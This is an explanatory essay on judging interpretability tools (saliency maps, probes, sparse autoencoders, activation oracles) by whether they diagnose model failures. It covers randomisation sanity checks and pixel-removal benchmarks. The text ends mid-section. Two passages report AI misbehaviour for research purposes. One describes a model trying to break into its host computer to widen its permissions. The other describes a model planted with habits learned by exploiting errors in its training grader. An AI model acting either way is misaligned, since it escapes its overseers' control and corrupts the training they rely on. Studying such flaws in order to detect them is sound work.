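# Judging Interpretability Tools by Whether They Diagnose Model Failures

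## What interpretability tools claim and why striking examples are weak evidence

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. No programmer wrote the rules it follows, so an engineer cannot read the code to find out why a chatbot invented a court case or why a classifier mistook a bus for a shed. Researchers build interpretability tools to help answer such questions. An interpretability tool is a method that takes a trained model and produces a claim about why the model behaves as it does.

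Such claims are hard to check because, for most networks, nobody has an independent account of the computation to compare them with. Researchers have usually introduced a new tool by showing cases in which its output looks right. Several of the best-known tools then did poorly when other people ran simple controls or compared them with methods that need fewer resources. This history has pushed part of the field towards a stricter standard, familiar from medicine, under which a tool earns trust by helping people diagnose a model's failures.

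### The main tools

Most of the tools work on activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every token each of its layers produces a new list, often thousands of numbers long. Researchers treat each list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, and much of the field's work is looking for meaningful directions in that space. Tools that use a model's internals are called white-box tools, while black-box tools use only inputs and outputs, for example by asking a model the same question in ten different wordings.

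A saliency map marks which parts of an input supposedly mattered for the output. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. The accompanying claim, that the network relied on the bright pixels, goes beyond this calculation, which describes tiny changes around one image and may be a poor guide to what would happen if someone blanked out the whole dog.

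A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input or output, such as whether a message is rude. A good probe supports the claim that the activations carry this information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random case with the property a higher score than a random case without it. Suppose a probe gives two rude messages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two polite ones 0.6 and 0.1. The rude message scores higher in three of the four rude-polite pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

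Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to break activations into parts without anyone choosing the property beforehand. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. "Sparse" means that nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. Each dictionary item is called a feature. To label one, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is strongest and writes down what they have in common. An SAE therefore comes with two claims. The first is that the sum is close to the original activation, which training enforces and anyone can measure. The second is that the labels are correct, for example that feature 4,217 means "apologies" and the model uses it that way, and nothing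 in training enforces this.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one common form, the new activation is h + α‖h‖·v/‖v‖, where h is the old activation, v is the direction, and α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of h. The claim is that the direction causally influences what the model does. A hard enough push in almost any direction will change the model's behaviour in some way, so a steering result needs a comparison with pushes in random directions.

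Two newer tools produce sentences. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder positions, followed by an ordinary question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and guessing the words just before or after the activations. The user gets an answer but no explanation of how the oracle reached it. Karvonen and colleagues describe the tool as giving up mechanistic understanding for a simple interface. They also warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express doubt.

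A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words without being asked a question about it. It consists of two models, one that writes the description and one that rebuilds the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the pair to minimize the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model does no better than always returning the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. They point out that this objective does not require the descriptions to be readable, let alone true. The descriptions are readable because the first model was initially trained on summaries, but they contain false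 statements about the input at a substantial rate. Given text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. The descriptions are more reliable about broad themes than about details. Their reliability has some practical importance because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

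### Why an exemplar proves little

An exemplar is a single striking case, usually picked by a tool's makers, that is meant to show that the tool works. One well-known exemplar from early SAE work was a feature for "God" in a deliberately simple 512-neuron model. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that when people looked more closely at features like this, one labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. This can happen without anyone faking anything, because the first texts people look at can fit the label even if later ones do not.

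Selection is half the trouble. The other half is that an exemplar looks right when it agrees with what the onlooker already expected. If a classifier correctly labels a photograph "dog" and the saliency map lights up the dog, the map seems to have found the reason. But anyone could have drawn that map without access to the network, and a method that merely traces the outlines of objects would draw it too. (Some saliency methods do turn out to give nearly the same picture for a network with scrambled weights.)

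Tools that answer in fluent English are, if anything, more exposed to this. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a confound called text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader would. If such an oracle correctly says that a film review is positive, its answer looks the same as one from an oracle that had picked up something about the model's processing beyond the words.

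An invented example shows why hand-picked exemplars are weak evidence. Suppose an SAE-style dictionary contains 10,000 random directions, and 1% of them look coherent by chance because the five or ten texts that score highest on them happen to share a topic. That gives 100 convincing exemplars, far more than any paper has room for. Now suppose that 60% of the items in a working dictionary of the same size are coherent, which gives 6,000 to choose from. The teams behind the two dictionaries could print equally impressive pages of features. If each team instead printed twenty features drawn at random, the working dictionary would yield around twelve coherent features and the random one usually none. The dictionaries differ in their rate of coherent features, which readers can't estimate from the best cases alone.

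The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a result if the tool works, divided by the probability of the same result if it does not:

LR = P(result | tool works) / P(result | tool does not work)

The odds after seeing a result should equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. For the result "the makers could show a convincing exemplar", the top and bottom of the fraction are both close to 1. The bottom is close to 1 because, if the random items are independent, the chance that all 10,000 look incoherent is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, and a reader who gave the tool even odds before seeing the exemplar should still give it even odds afterwards. This conclusion does not depend much on the 1% figure. If only one random item in 10,000 looked coherent, the useless dictionary would still yield an exemplar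 63% of the time, and the ratio would rise only to about 1.6.

Exemplars are still useful for showing a newcomer what a tool's output looks like, which a table of scores cannot do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as the purpose of their case studies, which include the tool's mistakes. In one case, Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's descriptions already mention "rabbit", the rhyme the model goes on to produce, but they also refer to an earlier line of text that does not exist.

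Striking examples are also a good source of hypotheses, if someone then tests them. In the couplet case, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed the related words too. They then turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", although the steering succeeded only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description had picked up something the model uses in this couplet, but it doesn't show how often other descriptions would do the same.

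### What a failure adds

Diagnosing a model's failures is a harder test of a tool than producing striking examples. Suppose researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, so that they know the right diagnosis in advance. Suppose also that investigators with a working tool would find the flaw 8 times in 10, and that investigators with a useless one would still find it 2 times in 10, by luck or by talking to the model. Finding the flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises even odds that the tool works to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Finding a second, unrelated flaw raises the odds to 16 to 1. Missing the first flaw would instead have a ratio of 0.2/0.8, which lowers even odds to 1 to 4. Striking examples provide no such evidence against a tool, because papers don't report the searches that failed to find any.

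That calculation depends heavily on the 2 in 10 figure, which has to be measured. If investigators without the tool already found the flaw 7 times in 10, a useless tool would appear to succeed 7 times in 10, and the ratio would shrink to 0.8/0.7, about 1.14. This is why it is useful to measure uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it. Uplift is 60 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second. The second case is realistic. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could identify hallucinations (fluent statements by a model that are false or unsupported) from a single activation, which alone would have made a good exemplar, but they also found that simply prompting a model did the job well.

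Another advantage of failures is that the right answer is often not the one an onlooker would guess. In 2021, researchers based mostly at Carnegie Mellon University described an image model that detects tennis rackets, whose developer suspects that it has learned to treat the presence of a person as a sign of a racket. If the suspicion is right, a correct saliency map should highlight the player, and a map that neatly traces the racket is wrong, even though it would look best in a paper. Mistaken diagnoses also tend to get caught because they can be tested. In this case, someone can paint out the player and see whether the model still reports a racket.

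Unlike planted flaws, flaws that arise naturally come with no answer key, so researchers have to construct a partial one from experiments on the model. How far results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones is a difficult empirical question.

### Who proposed the standard

The Carnegie Mellon group concluded from cases like the racket that researchers should treat explanation methods as only potential diagnostics until someone has shown that they work for a well-defined problem. Doctors treat X-rays and heart monitors in much the same way. Each instrument is useful for the specific problems on which it has been shown to work, though neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health in general.

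They separated two questions that evaluations tend to conflate: whether an explanation is faithful and whether it is useful. An explanation is faithful if it meets its own technical objective, for instance if changing the regions it marks as important changes the prediction. It is useful if it helps a person do a particular job better. A method can produce faithful explanations that are not useful. Their procedure starts by naming the job precisely ("find reliance on an object that usually appears alongside the target", rather than "debug the model") and checking that ordinary methods do not already suffice. The next step is to test the method on models with a known, artificially induced correlation, and the last is to run trials in which data scientists have to say which models are faulty.

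Stephen Casper made a more combative version of the argument in his 2023 blog series, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence". Filan (2023) interviewed Casper, by then a doctoral student at MIT, about the series and about a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden inside neural networks. Casper complained that researchers kept treating hypotheses as conclusions. If a visualisation of one neuron looks like a dog, the idea that the neuron detects dogs is still only a hypothesis. Showing that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things is a weak test, since a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Casper becomes interested when deleting the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs, including in unfamiliar kinds of picture, while everything else still works.

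From this Casper derived three ways to show that a tool is useful: using it to predict how a model will behave on unusual inputs, to guide a deliberate change to the model, or to replace the model with something simpler. The first is closest to ordinary debugging, and it requires finding bugs that people did not already know about. Searching the test data for mistakes will find the known kind of bug without any interpretability tool, but it will not find a hidden trigger that appears nowhere in the data. A tool that finds such a trigger has done something the easier method could not. Casper also insisted on comparing interpretability tools with every other method for the same job, and objected to judging them more leniently because they are more interesting.

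To illustrate the state of the field, Casper looked up every paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and Casper judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find convincing. Four papers are a tiny sample, and Casper was the only judge. The later posts were a stricter test of the standard because they stated it before the evidence came in. In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, and afterwards judged that the paper had done three of the ten things on the list, including a proof of concept on a useful kind of task. The seven it had not done included finding and removing a harmful behaviour more effectively than rival methods. Some readers replied that learning whether SAEs work at all on a large model was valuable in itself. That is fair, but whether the tool helps anyone fix a model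 is a separate question.

The large developers have since moved somewhat towards Casper's position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems and measuring progress by empirical feedback. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme of fully understanding networks towards monitoring models and tracing unwanted behaviours to their root causes. These new priorities mean more tests of the demanding kind, but they are not evidence of how well the tools will do on them.

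### Detecting, locating, explaining, repairing

"Diagnosing a failure" can mean detecting, locating, explaining or repairing it, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another. Suppose an assistant that books flights sometimes makes up a flight number. Detecting the failure means identifying the bookings with made-up numbers. Locating it means finding the part of the prompt, layer of the network or batch of training data where it arises. Explaining it means giving a cause that would let someone predict when it will happen again. For example, training may have rewarded the assistant for always supplying a number, even when its search returned nothing. Repairing it means changing the model so that it stops making up numbers but keeps its other abilities.

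A tool that succeeds at one of these jobs may fail at another. A probe might flag nearly every invented number, with an AUROC of 0.98, without indicating the cause. A tool can also help explain a failure while giving little or no help in detecting it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated investigators examine a model with a planted set of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The habits all came from the model having learned to exploit supposed errors in the automatic grader used to train such models. Investigators with an NLA identified that common cause more often than investigators without one, but they did not find significantly more of the habits. Counting only the habits found would therefore have missed the tool's benefit.

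Intuition seems to go wrong most easily when researchers try to repair a model. *The Story So Far* describes an investigation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that sometimes tried to break into the computer it was running on to give itself wider permissions. Anthropic's researchers used an SAE and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these episodes. When they tried the obvious fix of blocking those features, the model became more aggressive. The features had probably contributed to the model's restraint by helping it recognise that an action was risky and should not go ahead. The SAE had found features that affected the behaviour, and their labels may well have been accurate, but anyone who blocked them on the assumption that they caused the break-in attempts would still have made the model worse.

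## Randomisation tests of saliency maps

If a saliency map would look the same whatever a network had learned, it cannot help find what the network learned wrongly. In 2018 a group based mostly at Google Brain built a simple test on this idea, and some popular methods failed it. Saliency maps are no longer central to the field, but researchers have applied the same idea to newer tools, for example by training SAEs on networks with random weights.

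### How the maps are made

An image classifier gives each possible class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Write S(x) for the score of one class, say "dog", on an image x. The simplest saliency map, the one based on tiny changes to each pixel, is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all the pixels together, working back from the score to the pixels one layer at a time.

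Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, giving x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A toy classifier that scores two-pixel images as 3x₁ − 2x₂ has the gradient (3, −2) for every image. For an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, gradient-times-input is (0, −10). The first pixel gets zero because it is black, although the score depends on it more than on the second. A related method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images from a blank baseline x̄ to the real image, then multiplies by x − x̄.

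Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Many networks are built from units that output max(z, 0), so that they are silent when their input z is negative. Ordinary backpropagation sends a gradient R back through such a unit only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that R must be positive:

R_new = R if the unit was active and R > 0, and 0 otherwise

Guided backpropagation discards all the evidence against the class at every layer. The resulting map is much cleaner, but it is no longer the derivative of any particular function. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map by adding up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, whose units still correspond to places in the image, and weighting each by its average gradient. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided backpropagation map to get fine detail.

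People understandably found saliency maps convincing. A raw gradient map tends to look like scattered speckle, whereas guided backpropagation produces the crisp outline of a bird when the network predicts "bird". Researchers often chose between methods by how good the maps looked.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared each method's maps for a trained network with its maps for the same network after some or all of its weights were randomised. They worked mainly with Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They replaced the weights of its top block, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and drew the maps again. Then they randomised the next block as well, and continued towards the input until no learned weights remained, after 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at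 a time while leaving the others alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. One uses the signs of the values and the other ignores them, so that a strongly negative pixel counts as important. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in them, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four scores were within 0.005 of zero, so a high score indicates a real resemblance.

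The gradient maps changed as the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues counted the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. In one example, Inception v4 was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights.

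Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many blocks had been randomised, and the unsigned correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input explains this. Even if random numbers replace the gradient, their product with the image still shows the image, and on MNIST the black background is always exactly zero. The signs carry information about the network, but someone who judges the map by its outline will miss it.

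The verdicts also depend somewhat on the similarity measure. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did, even though Grad-CAM passed.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only have memorised the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation maps also changed this time, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, which would look reasonable to someone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

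### The edge detector

An edge detector marks places where an image's brightness changes sharply, and it needs no neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found that it looked strikingly like some of them. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were also the methods whose maps barely changed under randomisation.

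A very small network shows how this can come about. Suppose it slides one 3×3 filter w over a grey image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. Let a be 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1

In a flat patch of sky all nine a's are the same, so every pixel there gets the same value in the map. Where the sky meets a roof, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the map. This happens with any filter, including a random one, so the network's architecture is enough to produce the edges without any learning.

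An edge map of a dog photograph highlights the dog because edges mark the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can affect people who read such a map as an explanation.

### How much of the finding survives

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced these results. An MNIST image contains only a digit. The right map for a trained network presumably highlights that digit. But a random network also responds mainly to the digit, because the rest of the image is empty, so the right map for it may highlight the digit too. If both maps are right, we can't judge the method by their similarity. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, might have the same problem.

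In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images people test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore proposed averaging the change in the map over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map rather than a class score, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. A method is insensitive to the network only if this difference is zero even when the tasks include some whose correct maps should differ.

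They then built such tasks. In one, they deleted half of the digit in some MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they added shapes next to the digits and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. In the most realistic task, they pasted together pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the photograph from the espresso's group. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both halves of the picture for a random network.

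This refutes the strongest claim in the 2018 paper, that some methods are independent of the model, because guided backpropagation clearly can respond to what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld accept that its maps hardly change under randomisation on the ordinary MNIST task, and that nobody should use a method that really is independent of the model for debugging. They also judged their new maps by eye, although knowing where the right answer was made this easier. The finding that remains is narrower but still damaging, because a person looking at a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary single-object photograph cannot tell a working classifier from a scrambled one. The X-ray example is also hard to explain away, since a trained network presumably relies on some parts of the bones more than others.

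*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) later criticised the randomisation test itself. It reported that guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients on a different kind of test. The researchers blurred the 30 regions of an image that a map marked as most important and measured how far the class score fell. An edge detector would have been a useful control, since blurring edges probably hurts most classifiers. Several of the researchers had a stake in the debate because they had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a rival method that also tends to do badly under randomisation. Their arguments do not depend on that stake.

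One argument is that randomising the top of a network changes its output less than it appears to, because large activations from the intact layers below still tend to dominate. A theorem in the paper shows that if one group of activations is at least ten times larger than another group of the same size, the smaller group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing it under random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map ought to stay similar too. This is a good reason to distrust the early steps of the 2018 procedure, but a much weaker reason to distrust the last step, where every block was random and the guided backpropagation maps still had not changed.

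*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests on image and text data and found that the results also depended on the randomisation technique. In its image tests, however, all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights, which fits the original pattern.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Whereas randomisation tests change the network, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) changes the images. If a saliency map correctly identifies the important pixels, deleting them should make the task harder. But images with deleted pixels look unlike anything the network saw in training, so its accuracy may fall simply because they are unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues therefore deleted the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image,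 trained new networks from scratch on the modified images, and measured their accuracy. They called this procedure RemOve And Retrain (ROAR).

A standard ImageNet network was 76.68% accurate on intact images. With 90% of the pixels deleted at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop to 0.5% therefore occurred because the damaged images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

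The saliency methods were also compared with random deletion. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random on three datasets and at every level of deletion, and no better than an edge detector. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both add noise to the image many times and compute a map for each noisy copy. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, while VarGrad takes their variance. Although the plain gradient passed the randomisation tests, which showed that it depends on the network's weights, it was worse than random at picking out the pixels that matter.

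ROAR also has a serious flaw, which is that a saliency map can score better simply because it removes pixels in clumps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting 90% of a bird photograph, neither of which used any information about a network. A retrained network had 62% accuracy after scattered random pixels were deleted, but 5.3% after one random rectangle was deleted. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so deleting scattered ones does little harm. Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps without using the network, so the blurring could not add any information about it. The blurred maps still scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. The same flaw may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that those methods tended to remove whole objects while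 the others removed more scattered pixels.

### Checks in 2025 and 2026

Papers that propose or compare saliency methods now routinely include the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer version to its own image model's maps and found low similarity after randomisation. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers chosen at random and also checked whether maps respond to changes in the structure of the input.

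*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports the most detailed recent numbers, averaged over 565 photographs. For VGG-16, an older image classifier, the similarity between maps before and after randomising all its layers was as follows.

| Method | Rank correlation, signs ignored | HOG similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 |
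| LRP (ε rule) | 0.341 | 0.457 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 |

The first four rows look much like the 2018 results. LIME and KernelSHAP work differently, by hiding patches of the image, measuring how the score changes, and fitting a simple model to the changes. KernelSHAP looks almost fully sensitive to the network on one measure and almost insensitive on the other, so either column alone would be misleading. The measures disagree because the patches follow the image's contours, which gives the maps the same edges whatever the network does, while the importance of each patch changes.

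*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a case where two measures of similarity disagreed after full randomisation. One type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which on its own would suggest that the map failed the test, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity was high because the maps were smooth and had no negative values, as it would be for any two maps of that kind.

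Researchers no longer automatically drop a method because it fails the test. The new method in *Playing the Network Backward* kept a rank correlation of 0.454 on a transformer-based image model, the highest of any method tested on it, and the paper concedes the failure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced SplitLRP, whose maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised. The paper cites the test's shortcomings and uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. That seems too lenient here, because the last layers turn what the network has detected into class scores, and a map that ignores them can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

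Other checks measure faithfulness more directly, but they don't agree with one another, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls without the features marked as important, and sufficiency is how far it falls with only those features. If a network can recognise a bicycle from either wheel, a map that marks only one wheel does well on sufficiency, because one wheel is enough, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the network can still use the other wheel.

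Intervening on the network gives a stricter comparison. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, to score 116 SAE features, and then measured the effect of steering the model with each feature. With a linear probe, the scores correlated at 0.256 with the size of the measured effects and at about zero with their direction. The probe's own weights, which need no attribution method, correlated at 0.410 with the direction.

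### What a pass is worth

A program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and print the resulting noise as a saliency map. Changing a single weight would change the whole picture, so the program would pass the randomisation test with a nearly perfect score while explaining nothing. Binder and colleagues proved a version of this for SSIM, in which one factor is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

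where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero and the factor is tiny, so noise gets close to the best possible score. This may be part of the reason why noisy gradient maps did so well in 2018. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but that nobody should use it to rank the methods that pass.

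A failure is much more informative than a pass, provided that the scrambling changed what the network does and that the right map would have changed with it. In that case, a method that still gives the same map cannot explain what the network learned, however well the map matches the object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for such methods, also gives more weight to a failure than to a pass. It asks authors to report at least one of the 2018 tests, and advises against making strong claims about a model's reasoning from a method that is largely insensitive to the model's parameters. It also asks for separate measures of faithfulness and stability, because a method can pass the randomisation test without its maps showing what the network relied on. Testing whether the maps do show this requires cases in which the right answer is known, such as classifiers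 with planted bugs.

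## Random baselines and practical tests for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tested SAEs against random baselines, as they did with saliency maps. One group trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and another built SAEs that were themselves partly random. On the usual metrics, both scored surprisingly close to ordinary SAEs on trained models. Other groups tried SAEs on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests, and found that simpler methods usually did better. How much these results count against SAEs depends a lot on what was random and which methods the SAEs were compared with.

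### Superposition and the SAE objective

Many neurons, the individual units of a network, seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

Suppose a network has two dimensions and stores three concepts, in directions 120° apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activation measures 1 along that concept's direction and cos 120° = −0.5 along each of the other two. Units that ignore negative values would correctly detect only the first concept. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, each measures only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Storing concepts this way therefore works best when few are present at once, and it works much better in many dimensions. In the 2,304-dimensional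 activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

f = σ(Wx + c)

Each row of W determines what one feature responds to, c is a learned constant, and σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions, weighted by these strengths, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

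‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to total feature strength, and λ sets its weight. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so k is only an average per activation. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Researchers hope that, if the network stores concepts as sparse directions, those directions will give the sparsest accurate reconstruction of its activations.

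### From the Golden Gate Bridge to coffins

Two Anthropic papers made SAEs popular. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed the activations of a very small language model and found features for things such as DNA sequences and legal language. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to about 34 million features. The best known is for the Golden Gate Bridge. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, and some could steer the model. When the researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, Claude's advice changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

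Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce such results. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and ready-made SAEs with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. The basic demonstrations worked. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it activated more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. Turning the feature up made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

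Other features did not fit their labels. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own. Another, labelled "climate change", was active on 96.67% of tokens.

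When features had similar labels, the labels were also a poor guide to how the features differed. Layer 18 had five coffee features, so Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the café culture label. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Steering was also fragile. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a coefficient of 5 and tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8.

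Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so they do not show how often such failures happen. It is also often unclear what went wrong. The "coff" feature, for example, may be a good feature with a bad label, but a bad label would still mislead someone who relies on it to diagnose a model. The obvious way to estimate how often these failures happen is to sample features at random and score them, though this works only if the scores are meaningful.

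### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each activation was the sum of about 20 of these, each scaled by a random strength. They then trained four SAE designs on the activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which organises its features in a hierarchy. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which are unknown for a real model. Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest SAE direction, and counted anything above 0.8 as a good match.

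When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9% (roughly 220 to 290 features). Almost all the features those three recovered were among the most common. This is particularly bad for diagnosis, because the feature behind an unusual failure is likely to be rare.

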